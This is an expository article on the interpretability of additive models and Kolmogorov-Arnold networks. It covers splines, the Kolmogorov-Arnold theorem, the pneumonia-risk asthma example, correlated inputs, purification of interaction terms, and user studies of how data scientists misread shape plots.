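# Interpretability of networks built from learnable one-variable functions

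## Networks built from one-variable functions

Some machine-learning models consist entirely of learned one-variable functions combined by addition. A one-variable (or univariate) function takes one number and returns one number, so it can be plotted as a single curve. Additive models, which come from statistics, have one such curve for each input. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which took their present form in 2024, arrange the curves in layers, so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others. Much of the interest in both comes from the hope that they are interpretable, meaning that a person can look at the curves and understand how the model turns its inputs into a prediction.

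The standard neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), has no such curves. Each of its nodes multiplies every input by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A node with two inputs might compute σ(0.8x₁ − 1.3x₂ + 0.2), where σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved that a single layer of such nodes between input and output can approximate practically any function as closely as one likes, provided the layer has enough nodes. Their proof doesn't make it easier for a person to understand what an MLP has learned. Whatever it has learned about x₁ is spread across all the weights applied to x₁ and all the nodes that follow, and plotting the effect of any one weight gives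 only a straight line.

### Additive models and KAN layers

An additive model predicts with a sum of one learned function per input:

y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each fᵢ is a shape function. A model of house prices might have one for floor area and another for the age of the building. A reader can compute a prediction by hand by finding the height of each curve at the house's values and adding the heights. Some additive models then pass the sum through a fixed final function, such as one that turns any number into a probability. Moving x₁ from a to b changes the sum by f₁(b) − f₁(a), whatever values the other inputs have. The heights are a little arbitrary, since adding 3 to one curve and subtracting 3 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Fixing each curve's average height at zero removes this ambiguity.

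A sum of one-variable functions is simple, but it cannot represent interactions between inputs, such as the product xy. For any sum f₁(x) + f₂(y), the value at (1,1), minus the values at (1,0) and (0,1), plus the value at (0,0), is 0, because each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The same calculation for xy gives 1, so no f₁ and f₂, however complicated, can add up to xy.

A KAN gets round this by stacking. Every node in a KAN layer is a small additive model of the numbers in the layer before it:

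xₗ₊₁,ⱼ = Σᵢ φₗ,ⱼ,ᵢ(xₗ,ᵢ)

Here xₗ,ᵢ is number i in layer l, and φₗ,ⱼ,ᵢ is the learned function on the connection from that number to node j of the next layer. The formula comes from *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the architecture. φ is usually called an edge function because it sits on a connection, or edge, of the network's diagram. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that φ is placed there because it has one index for the number it starts from and another for the node it leads to, so each such pair has its own function. The node only adds the values it receives. An MLP, by contrast, has learned numbers on its connections and a fixed curve at each node.

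A network that uses only one-variable curves and addition can multiply two numbers. In the conference version of *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a trained network does this through the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). One hidden node computes h₁ = x + y, with straight lines on its two incoming edges. The other computes h₂ = x² + y², with parabolas on its edges. The output node adds ½h₁² and −½h₂. For x = 2 and y = 3, the hidden values are 5 and 13, and the output is 12.5 − 6.5 = 6. KAN papers write this network's shape as [2,2,1], for two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output. It has 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6 curves.

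### Splines and grid size

A computer stores each curve as a list of adjustable numbers. In the original KANs and some additive models, these numbers describe a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined at fixed points. The points form a grid, and the number of intervals between them is the grid size, G.

A spline can be written as a weighted sum of local bumps. In the simplest kind, which has straight pieces, each grid point has a tent-shaped bump that equals 1 at that point, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring points, and stays at 0 beyond them. For example, a spline on the range from 0 to 1 with grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1 has three tents. If training gives them weights of 0, 1 and 0.5, the spline's value at x = 0.75 is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, because the last two tents both equal 0.5 there and the first equals 0. Reducing the last weight from 0.5 to 0 would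 lower the curve between 0.5 and 1 but leave it unchanged to the left of 0.5, so training can correct one stretch of a curve without disturbing the rest.

KANs usually use cubic pieces, which join so smoothly that the grid points are not visible. The spline's order, k, is the degree of its pieces, so k is 1 for the tents and 3 for cubics. A spline of order k on G intervals has G + k adjustable coefficients. The polynomial in the first interval has k + 1 free coefficients. In each later interval, the polynomial must match the previous one at the join in height and in its first k − 1 derivatives. These k conditions leave only one of its k + 1 coefficients free, so the total is (k + 1) + (G − 1) = G + k. The tent example has G = 2 and k = 1, which gives its three heights, and a cubic spline on five intervals has eight coefficients.

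The full edge function of Liu and colleagues has one more ingredient:

φ(x) = w_b · silu(x) + w_s · spline(x), with silu(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The silu is a fixed smooth curve that is close to 0 for large negative x and close to x for large positive x. At the start of training, the spline is almost flat at zero and w_s equals 1, so every edge function begins as a scaled silu, and training then changes its shape. The weights w_b and w_s are redundant in principle, but Liu and colleagues kept them to control the overall size of each function. A plot of an edge function has to show the whole sum, because the spline is only the correction to the silu.

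This flexibility requires more parameters. A [2,5,1] KAN has 15 curves, which take 120 coefficients as cubic splines on five intervals, while an MLP of the same shape has 15 weights and 6 constants. Liu and colleagues respond that a KAN usually needs far fewer nodes than an MLP for the same task. They also trained a [2,5,1] KAN on 1,000 samples of a two-variable formula while refining the grid in steps from 3 points to 1,000. The error on the training samples dropped with each refinement except the last, but the error on fresh samples fell until about G = 50 and then rose. They expected the minimum roughly there because the network has about 15G coefficients, which equals the number of samples at G ≈ 67. Beyond that, the curves have enough freedom to fit peculiarities of the training samples. A finer grid therefore permits a more complicated curve even when the underlying function is simple,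 which can also make the curve harder to read.

### The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem

KANs take their name from a theorem of the 1950s. David Hilbert had included in his famous list of 23 problems the conjecture that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be put together from functions of two. Vladimir Arnold refuted it, and in 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved something much stronger. Every continuous function of n variables, each running from 0 to 1, has an exact representation

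f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ Φⱼ( φⱼ,₁(x₁) + … + φⱼ,ₙ(xₙ) ), with j running from 1 to 2n + 1

in which all the functions on the right are continuous functions of one variable. The φ are the inner functions and the 2n + 1 Φ are the outer ones. In the notation above this is a KAN of shape [n, 2n+1, 1]; for two variables it has ten inner and five outer functions.

Hornik and colleagues' result for MLPs allows some error and lets the number of nodes grow as the error shrinks. Kolmogorov's representation is exact and uses a small, fixed number of functions, so the shapes of those functions must account for all the complexity of f. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) proves a shortened version of the theorem in a few lines by giving up continuity, and this version illustrates the point. For x = 0.12 and y = 0.34, the inner functions spread the digits apart with zeros,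 giving 0.1020 and 0.0304, and addition interleaves them into 0.1324. That number contains both inputs, so a single outer function can map it to the value of f there.

The trick works for every f, but the curves it produces are practically impossible to interpret. The codes 0.1999 and 0.2000 are adjacent, yet they represent (0.19, 0.99) and (0.20, 0.00), which are at opposite edges of the square. Even for a function as simple as f(x, y) = y, the outer curve has to drop from 0.99 to 0 between these codes, and it has similar drops along its whole length. The inner curves contain no information about f. The same is true of Kolmogorov's inner functions, which depend only on the number of variables, so they would be the same for a model of house prices and a model of the weather with the same number of inputs.

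Kolmogorov's inner functions are continuous but very rough. *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (Kurkova, 1991) explains them using the devil's staircase, a curve that climbs continuously although it is flat almost everywhere. Kolmogorov's construction repeatedly replaces the steps of such a staircase with smaller steps. The limit is a strictly increasing function whose graph is a fractal, with new detail at every magnification.

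This roughness is the main reason why researchers long thought the theorem useless for learning. In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed that it could give insight into neural networks. Girosi and Poggio replied in 1989 with *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. By Kurkova's account, they objected that the inner functions are highly non-smooth, and that the outer functions depend on the particular f, so no fixed formula with adjustable parameters covers them. Kurkova answered that neural networks need only approximations. Kolmogorov's proof requires the inner functions to take prescribed values on finitely many intervals, and combinations of S-shaped curves can do that to any accuracy. This argument is mathematically correct, but it did not make the theorem practical. Schmidt-Hieber calculates that to reduce the error for a function of d variables to a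 level set by a number m, Kurkova's construction needs more than m^(4+d) weights, while standard methods need about m^d.

Later constructions reduced the roughness but did not eliminate it. Some inner functions never change by more than their input does. *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* (2017) uses such functions because very rough ones take a lot of memory and computation to store and evaluate. These functions can still have corners everywhere. In *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2-Smoothness*, Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025) cite a result by Anatoli Vitushkin which implies that the exact theorem is false if the functions must be smooth. They build a smooth version that is only approximate and needs more outer functions for greater accuracy.

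Liu and colleagues agreed that the theorem in its original form had been "theoretically sound but practically useless", and they dropped that form. They observed that the inner functions form one layer and the outer functions form a second layer of the same type, so a designer can choose any width and stack as many layers as the task needs. They also argued that the worst case matters little because most functions in science and daily life are smooth and consist of simple steps that each involve few variables.

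One experiment in the conference version supports using deeper networks. The target was a function of four variables, exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))), and the training set had 3,000 points. A three-layer KAN of shape [4,2,1,1], which matches the formula's sequence of squares, sines and exponential, learned smooth curves, and its error on new points stayed close to its training error. A two-layer KAN of shape [4,9,1], the shape given by Kolmogorov's theorem for four variables, learned curves on some edges that oscillated too wildly to read. It also had larger errors and began to overfit on fine grids.

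Liu and colleagues knew of no counterpart to the theorem for deeper networks. Their own theorem assumes that a function can be represented by smooth edge functions in a network of some given shape, which they call a strong assumption. If it holds, splines can approximate the function with an error that shrinks like G^−(k+1). For cubic splines (k = 3), the error falls by a factor of 16 each time the grid size G doubles. Neither theorem guarantees that a smooth representation exists for a given task, that training will find it, or that its curves will mean anything to a person, so these remain empirical questions.

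### What a curve shows in each kind of model

In an additive model, a shape function shows everything its input contributes to the sum. The only steps left are addition and perhaps the fixed final function. A curve in a KAN, however, shows only one step of a longer computation. The multiplication network above is small enough to show how much difference this makes.

In that network, the input x passes through two curves, a straight line towards h₁ and a parabola towards h₂. The parabola's contribution cancels exactly against part of ½h₁², so the output is xy, which is a straight line in x with slope y. When y is 3, raising x from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the output; when y is −3, the same change subtracts 3. A reader used to additive models would look at the parabola and wrongly conclude that the output depends on the size of x and not on its sign. No single curve shows the true relationship, so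 the reader has to trace both paths from x to the output and do the algebra to find it.

Curves further into the network are also harder to interpret because their horizontal axis is a hidden value, a number computed inside the network. Unlike floor area, the hidden value h₂ has no unit or meaning until someone works out which edges feed it. Its range also depends on training. In Liu and colleagues' software, a grid of five intervals initially covers −1 to 1, and the program stretches it if the hidden values spread further, for example from −3 to 3. Part of each curve's appearance is also arbitrary. Adding 5 to the line that carries x into h₁ and shifting the next curve 5 units to the right changes both plots but leaves the network's function the same.

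A reader can trace six curves in a minute, but a layer that connects 100 nodes to 100 nodes has 10,000, too many to do the algebra by eye. KAN users therefore often prune a network before reading it and use symbolic fitting to replace curves with named functions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that the explicit structure of KANs helps with interpretation, but that nobody has yet convincingly shown that KANs work at the scale of large language models.

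### Three questions to ask of a plotted curve

A plot of a learned curve is accurate in the narrow sense that the model contains that function. Whether the plot helps anyone understand the model depends on three other things, each of which needs a separate test. Barez and colleagues propose measures for all three as part of a wider scheme for judging explanations of neural networks.

A learned curve is stable if retraining produces it again. Training starts from random numbers, and a different random seed or a slightly different setting can lead to another network that predicts equally well. For example, the identity 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)² gives the product xy and fits a [2,2,1] network, as the earlier identity does, but a network that found it would have no parabola on any edge leaving an input. Additive models can vary in this way too, and *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good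 Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) presents a method for approximating the whole collection of additive models that do nearly as well as the best one, so that users can compare their shape functions. Barez and colleagues measure stability by repeating the analysis under several seeds and averaging the similarity over all pairs of results. For KANs, the comparison has to allow for hidden nodes that come out in another order and for hidden values that have shifted or changed scale. An unstable curve may still describe its own network correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a discovery about the data.

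An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, which one can test by changing the part of the model it describes. A tall curve may matter little, because another curve cancels it or because the next function is flat over the range where its output falls. To test whether the model relies on a curve, one can replace it with a constant, such as its average height, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Barez and colleagues express the result as the share of performance lost, so that a fall in a model's score from 0.90 to 0.45 gives 0.5. They recommend comparing it with the loss from removing randomly chosen parts of the same size, since a large loss might otherwise only mean that damage anywhere in the model would hurt its performance.

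Work on additive models has mostly taken for granted that readers draw correct conclusions from a plot of a one-variable function. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) points out that many papers in the field tacitly assume anyone can understand any such function by plotting it, including papers whose methods produce very complicated shapes, and that this assumption is sometimes too strong. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues collected ratings of mental effort from 57 participants, using 144 plots of shape functions, and found that a simple model based on the number of kinks in a curve could predict the ratings. But people can find a smooth, simple curve effortless to read and still misread it, for instance by taking it for a fact about the world when it describes only the model. A more direct test of understanding, which Barez and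 colleagues recommend, asks people to predict what the model will do on new cases, with and without the explanation, and measures the difference in their accuracy.

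## Pneumonia risk: reading the curves of an additive model

The standard example of a useful shape function comes from a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a large project on the cost of healthcare compared machine-learning methods for this task, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method, which learns if-then rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule described the records correctly. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of other patients. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to admissions, because hospitals following it would have sent home patients who had survived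 thanks to hospital care.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but they had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatics. They still rejected the networks because they had no way to find other patterns like it. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive unusually aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers instead used logistic regression, an additive model in which every shape function is a straight line. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but changing one weight corrected this.

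Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem two decades later with a more flexible additive model. Their records cover 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and describe each with 46 inputs, including age, earlier illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. The model has 46 one-variable terms and 10 pairwise terms, which are functions of two inputs and can represent interactions between them. The researchers first fitted the best sum of one-variable functions. They then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each explained, and tested on held-back data to decide how many to keep.

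The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They also trained models on a second, larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The less readable models in the comparison, random forests and LogitBoost, combine many decision trees.

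| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Additive with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Additive, one-variable terms only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The gaps between models on the pneumonia data are all below 0.02, so the ranking matters less than the fact that the readable model lost no accuracy. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, and the additive model with pairs beat it by nearly as much.

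The new model also contained the asthma pattern, visible in its own plot. An expert can delete the term, which sets its contribution to zero for every patient, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues found two more suspicious terms that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also receive earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers recommended investigating these two terms further before editing them.

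Such edits depend on medical judgement. Few asthmatics in the records went without intensive care, so the data provide little evidence of how high the redrawn score should be. The edit can't be checked on the test set either, because the asthmatics in it received the same care as those in the training set. A corrected model would probably perform slightly worse on it.

### Reading a shape function

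In the pneumonia model's plot for age, the horizontal axis runs from 18 to 106 years, and the vertical axis gives age's contribution to the risk score. This contribution stays near −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches 0.20 at 82 and 0.35 at 86.

Caruana and colleagues subtract from each curve its mean over the training patients, so zero on the vertical axis means average. They put the overall level of risk into a single constant. A score of −0.27 therefore means a lower risk than the average patient in these data, most of whom were between 60 and 90. In a hospital with younger patients, the same curve would sit higher. For a yes/no input, centring also gives a score to people without the condition. If 10% of patients had a condition that lowered the score by 0.5, the plot would show −0.45 for them and +0.05 for everyone else.

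The scores are in log-odds. If p is the probability of death, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The model adds the constant and all the scores to get a total s, and its fixed final function converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

With a baseline risk of 10%, the constant is ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2. A patient aged 86 whose other scores are all zero has a total of −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85, which corresponds to a risk of 13.6%. At age 40, the total is −2.47 and the risk is 7.8%. One extra point multiplies the odds by e ≈ 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the patient's starting risk. It raises a risk of 10% to 23%, and a risk of 88% to 95%.

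A curve also continues across ranges that contain no data. The pneumonia dataset has no patients with a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute, so the model's nearly flat curve over that range is not evidence that these rates are equally safe. For 91% of patients, the value is 0, a code for "normal or not measured". Caruana and colleagues noticed this only because the curve had an odd shape. They recommend placing a histogram of the training data next to each curve, so that readers can see how many patients each part is based on.

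Error bars give another indication of how reliable the curves are. The researchers trained 100 copies of the model on random resamples of the patients and drew a bar of one standard deviation above and below the curve at each age. On the age curve, risk jumps slightly at 67, where the bars are fairly narrow, so the jump may be real. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain it by changing people's activity, insurance and willingness to seek care. The curve also falls after age 100, but the bars there are wide enough to be consistent with no change, and the fall is probably due to chance because the data include few patients that old. The bars cover only variation between resamples with the same training method, so a different method could still produce a curve outside them.

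A pairwise term needs two horizontal axes, so the usual plot is a heat map, in which colour represents the score. In the heat map for age and cancer, risk is highest for the youngest patients with cancer and declines for those who have it later in life. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age. Caruana and colleagues think the difference between childhood and adult cancers explains the pattern. A heat map is harder to use than a curve, as *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) acknowledges. To find the full effect of being 30 and having cancer, a reader must add the height of the age curve at 30, the score for cancer and the score shown by the colour at the matching point on the heat map.

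A model is also harder to read when it has many terms. The readmission model has 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, too many to look through, so Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's score. For one patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, the six largest terms add 1.49 points. The baseline risk of 8.9% corresponds to −2.3 in log-odds and 93% to about 2.6, so all the terms together must add almost 5 points. The six largest account for less than a third of that. Caruana and colleagues report that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to any one patient, which is still a lot of plots to read.

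### Explainable boosting machines and neural additive models

Caruana and colleagues learned their curves with decision trees, and later work calls additive models of this type explainable boosting machines. A small tree cuts the range of one input at a few points and assigns a constant to each piece. Training fits such a tree to the model's current errors, adds it to that input's curve, and repeats this for each input in turn over many cycles. Because each tree uses one input and is constant on each piece, an input's trees add up to a one-variable step function. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) writes such a curve as a list of heights, one for each bin of the input's range. Most current additive models bin continuous inputs this way.

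Splines, the older choice, produce smoother curves. On the pneumonia data, a spline model captured the main trends, such as the increase in risk with age, but it missed details and was only about as accurate as logistic regression. Some of those details may have been noise, but the loss of accuracy suggests that others were real.

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced the trees with neural networks. Each input has its own small MLP, and the model adds the outputs. Training adjusts all the MLPs together. Plotting an MLP's output over a range of input values shows its whole shape function, so nobody needs to interpret the weights. Agarwal and colleagues stress that these plots describe exactly how the model computes a prediction.

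Ordinary MLPs were poor at learning sudden jumps. The researchers tested this with 100 evenly spaced points whose probabilities they drew at random, so a perfect fit required a very jagged curve. A standard network with 1,024 hidden nodes drew a fairly smooth line through them. Their alternative node computes f(eʷ(x − b)), where w and b are learned numbers and f is a fixed function. A weight of w = 4 gives a slope of about 55, so a small change in w can create a steep step. These nodes overfit easily and need strong regularization during training.

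Agarwal and colleagues trained a collection of models and, for each input, drew every model's curve as a semi-transparent line on the same graph. The lines spread apart where the models disagree. Shading behind them shows the density of the data, and the models disagree most where data are scarce.

Neural additive models and explainable boosting machines were about equally accurate in the tests. Leaving out interactions reduced accuracy more on some datasets than on others. For deaths in intensive care, the neural additive model reached an AUC of 0.830, compared with 0.832 for an unrestricted neural network. For house prices in California, the additive model's typical error was 14% larger than the unrestricted network's. House prices depend on the combination of latitude and longitude, and a sum of separate curves cannot represent that.

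*InstaSHAP* (2025) summarises later work on tabular data (data that fit in a spreadsheet) and concludes that one-variable and pairwise terms are often enough for state-of-the-art accuracy, but that few researchers have examined this for images or text. In *KANFIS*, Yong, Pei and colleagues (2026) report good results for a related model that sums bell-shaped and S-shaped functions of single inputs. Its error on a Parkinson's disease dataset was 0.040, the same as a KAN's and well below an MLP's 0.053.

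*KANFIS* also shows how a label can mislead where a curve would not. Yong and colleagues translate the sums into if-then rules, including this one for a power plant: if exhaust vacuum is low and air pressure is medium and humidity is high, output rises. The formula behind the rule adds three separate contributions, with weights of 2.96, 0.14 and 0.16. Low exhaust vacuum alone therefore supplies about 90% of the maximum effect, although the word "and" suggests that all three conditions must hold.

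### When inputs are correlated

A plot can be exact and still be one of many equally good plots. The clearest case has two inputs that are always equal, such as the same temperature in two columns of a table. For any function g, one can add g to the first curve and subtract it from the second:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + g(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − g(x₂)] whenever x₁ = x₂

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example and the correct prediction is x₁. A model with f₁(x) = x and a flat f₂ is right on every example, and so is one with the curves swapped. A third model, with f₁(x) = 3x and f₂(x) = −2x, is also right, but a reader would conclude from its downward-sloping second plot that x₂ lowers the prediction. Centring the curves does not show which model to choose, since all these lines can have an average of zero. More data of the same kind does not help either, because the models differ only on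 cases that never occur in the data. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, they predict 1, 0 and 3.

Testing for faithfulness does not remove the ambiguity. Replacing the curve −2x with a constant would make the third model's predictions much worse, so the test would correctly show that this model relies on x₂, but not that another model could ignore x₂ and predict just as well.

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It occurs when some set of one-variable functions, not all zero, adds up to a constant on every row of the data. This can happen even when the inputs are not linearly correlated. For example, if x₁ follows a bell curve symmetric about zero and x₂ is its absolute value, their correlation is zero, but a model can still use |x₁| in place of x₂.

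Exact duplicates are rare in practice, but near-duplicates are common. For the readmission patient above, the four largest terms came from the number of hospital stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Each count includes the stays in the shorter periods. Together the four terms add 1.11 points. The data may support that total well but give much less support for any particular way of dividing it between the four curves. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the curves of other inputs correlated with it.

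The same problem limits the asthma repair. Deleting the asthma term removes only the part of the treatment effect that this term contains. Asthmatics are more likely than others to wheeze or to have another lung disease, so the curves for those inputs may also contain some of the benefit of intensive care. The low score for chronic lung disease is consistent with this, but it could have a different cause.

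Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, proposed penalising such overlap during training. Their penalty is the average size of the correlation between the outputs of two shape functions, over all pairs of inputs:

R = average over i < j of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

Training then minimises the prediction error plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their first experiment the target was x₁, and x₂ had no effect of its own. The researchers trained neural additive models from 40 random starts in each setting. When x₁ and x₂ were identical, models without the penalty used both inputs, while models with it used only one, x₁ about as often as x₂. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of 1, the penalised models usually used x₁, the correct input. A moderate penalty removed the overlap without making predictions worse.

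A time-series example shows how the penalty can improve a plot. The model describes a quantity as the sum of a daily and a weekly pattern, each built from waves. The seventh wave of the weekly pattern has a period of exactly one day, so it is identical to the first wave of the daily pattern. The model can therefore add any amount of this wave to one pattern and subtract it from the other without changing the sum. With 400 waves per pattern, training without the penalty produced two curves that oscillated wildly and cancelled each other. Training with the penalty separated the daily and weekly patterns cleanly, and the fit was about as good.

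The penalty makes plots easier to read by imposing a convention of giving the effect to as few of the overlapping inputs as possible. For identical inputs, the random start still determines which one receives the effect, so two training runs can produce opposite plots. The convention suits someone who wants a short description of the model, but someone looking for every input connected with an outcome may miss some.

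### Moving effects into pairwise terms

Pairwise terms create another ambiguity, even when the inputs are independent. A function of x₁ and x₂ can contain any function of x₁ alone, so part of a one-variable curve can move into the heat map without changing any prediction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with yes/no inputs.

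A model that adds 1 point if a patient has both of two conditions, and nothing otherwise, can be written in more than one way. One version has no one-variable terms, only a pairwise table with a 1 in the cell for "both" and 0 elsewhere. Another starts from a constant of 0.25. Each condition adds 0.25 if present and subtracts 0.25 if absent, and the pairwise table adds 0.25 if the patient has both conditions or neither and subtracts 0.25 if the patient has only one. The total is still 1 for a patient with both conditions (4 × 0.25) and 0 for a patient with one or neither (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25). A reader would conclude from the first version that neither condition matters on its own, and from the second that each raises the score by half a point.

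Lengerich and colleagues resolve this by requiring that a pairwise term contain only what one-variable terms cannot express. Their procedure, called purification, subtracts the average of each row of the pairwise table from that row and adds it to the corresponding one-variable term. It then does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the averages of the one-variable terms into the constant. None of these steps changes the predictions. In the example, one pass turns the first version into the second.

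The averages depend on how common each combination of values is. The calculation above treats all four combinations as equally frequent. If instead each condition affects one patient in ten, independently of the other, the same function gives an average difference of 0.1 between having a condition and not having it, rather than 0.5, because most patients with one condition lack the other. Both numbers are correct, but for different populations. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that an effect has no definite meaning until one specifies the distribution of the data.

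The researchers applied purification to several trained models. In one model of California house prices, the original heat map for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, an error that the purified map did not have. That model used ordinary boosted trees with two splits, which do not favor one-variable terms. The procedure of Caruana and colleagues fits the one-variable terms first, so it should be less prone to such errors. Purification made no visible difference to the age curve in a model of intensive-care deaths, but it considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pairs. The shape of that curve near a value of 50 also depended on the distribution the researchers assumed.

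A claim that two inputs interact, or don't, holds only on a particular vertical scale, such as log-odds. For example, the product x₁x₂ contains an interaction, but its logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂, a sum of two one-variable functions. Purification does not resolve the case of identical inputs, because the uniqueness theorem behind it excludes data in which one input completely determines another.

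### Different methods, different curves

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (generalized additive models), measured how much these ambiguities matter in practice. They trained nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets, including the pneumonia records. The four best were explainable boosting machines, a second tree-based method, splines, and a method that favours flat curves by penalising every change of height. Their average AUCs were within 0.002 of each other, and their AUCs on the pneumonia data ranged only from 0.850 to 0.853, so there was almost no reason to choose between them on accuracy.

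Their curves nevertheless disagreed. On a dataset recording whether 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida reoffended, the spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the boosting machine showed almost none. At each step, this variant improves the curve for the most useful input instead of taking the inputs in turn, so it tends to ignore any input whose information is available from a stronger one. For length of stay, the spline curve rose steeply, while the flat-curve method showed no effect. Whether an auditor reported racial bias would have depended on which model they examined.

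Chang and colleagues argue that models which concentrate on few inputs are risky for this kind of audit, because the effect of race can remain in other inputs that look harmless. The same argument applies to the correlation penalty of Siems and colleagues. Chang and colleagues also found that the concentrated variant predicted less well for some small groups. On income data, its error was 5% higher than the standard version's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "other". In the defendant data, the largest gap was for a group of only 31 people, too few to support a firm conclusion.

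When two models' curves disagree, we can sometimes tell which is right. In intensive care records, the boosting machine's curve for a measure of lung function drops sharply at 332. Doctors often do not take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332. The drop is therefore a real feature of the data, but it does not reflect how lung function affects risk. The spline could not bend that sharply, and it underestimated the risk over the whole range from 300 to 600. The boosting machine's curve for blood pressure also dips near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, as they do patients with asthma.

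But trees can also produce jumps that don't exist. Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from a known additive model, so they could compare each learned curve with the true one. Every method did best on data generated by a model of its own kind. When the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based methods still produced an abrupt jump at 225. So a step in a boosting machine's curve, such as the one at age 67 in the pneumonia model, is weak evidence of a real threshold unless another type of model shows it too.

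Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models overall, and one co-author, Caruana, is a developer of the method. Their results favor these models less clearly. When they scored each method by its worst result across the generators, the flat-curve method came first with 54 out of 100, just ahead of the second tree-based method with 52. Explainable boosting machines scored 38 and splines 35.

### How people read the plots

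All of this assumes that the reader knows what the axes mean and watches for artefacts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists do this. The researchers first observed 11 employees of a large technology company working with census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model with its plots, and the other five used SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for another model's predictions among the inputs.

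The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which created a spike in the age curve much like the one at 332 in the hospital data. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. One user of the additive model saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three participants noticed that two inputs contained the same information about education, and one noticed that a category appeared under several names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

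Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, again dividing them between the two tools, and asked what the axes of each plot represented. For the plots of single inputs, 1.9% described the score axis accurately and another 7.5% described it partly. 43% only repeated the axis label, and almost half did not understand the axis, often taking the score for the model's prediction. These figures combine the users of both tools, so the shares for shape functions alone may differ. Participants with the additive model answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than those with SHAP, and they found the work less demanding.

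The researchers showed about half of the participants charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion and rated the model just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds gave the model a favourable rating. People with more experience in machine learning read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

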